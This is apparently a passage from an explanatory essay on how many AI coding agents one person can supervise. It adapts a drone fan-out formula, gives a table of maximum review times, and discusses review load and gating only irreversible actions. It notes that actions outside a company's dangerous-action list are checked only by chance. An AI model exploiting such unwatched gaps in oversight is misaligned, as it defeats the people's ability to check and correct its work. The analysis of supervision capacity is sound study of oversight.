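People who no longer approve each step can run several agents at once. The fan-out formula for drones roughly estimates how much time this leaves for checking. If each agent works for 40 minutes and then needs a review, a person with *n* agents can spend at most 40 / (*n* − 1) minutes on each review without keeping any agent waiting. The last column uses the 70 percent utilisation threshold from the missile experiment.

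| Agents per person | Longest review, no spare time | Longest review at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 9 | 5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 21 | 2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

These are upper limits, because the person also has to remember what each agent was doing. A programmer who returns to the fourth of five tasks needs time to recall what a good result would look like. The same need to reorient reduced the number of drones per coordinator.

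Agents differ from drones in two ways. First, an agent that has finished can usually wait for hours without harm, so its supervisor can avoid overload by letting work pile up. Second, a longer run does not necessarily mean a longer neglect time. The formula assumes that an unattended machine works acceptably throughout its neglect time, but an agent can misunderstand the task in the fifth minute and build on the mistake for another 35. Because it does not detect the mistake, it sends no request for help, and the supervisor finds a large amount of consistent, plausible work based on a wrong assumption.

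Experiments with simulated vehicles are still the main guide to supervising AI agents, but their numbers may not carry over to work such as programming. A supervisor can see a vehicle's position on a map at a glance but can't judge a program's quality that quickly, and reading unfamiliar code can take longer than flying a drone home.

Someone also has to review the extra output. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. The adopters may have been more productive anyway. But if a team submits 25 percent more pull requests and its reviewers work the same hours, they have 20 percent less time for each one.

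A company can protect that time by limiting how many agents each person runs, or by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting customer records or sending money. A programmer who receives three such requests a day can take ten minutes over each. Because the agent waits for approval, nobody has to spot a rare event while watching a screen. But the company then relies on its list of dangerous actions being correct, because other actions are checked only if the programmer happens to look.
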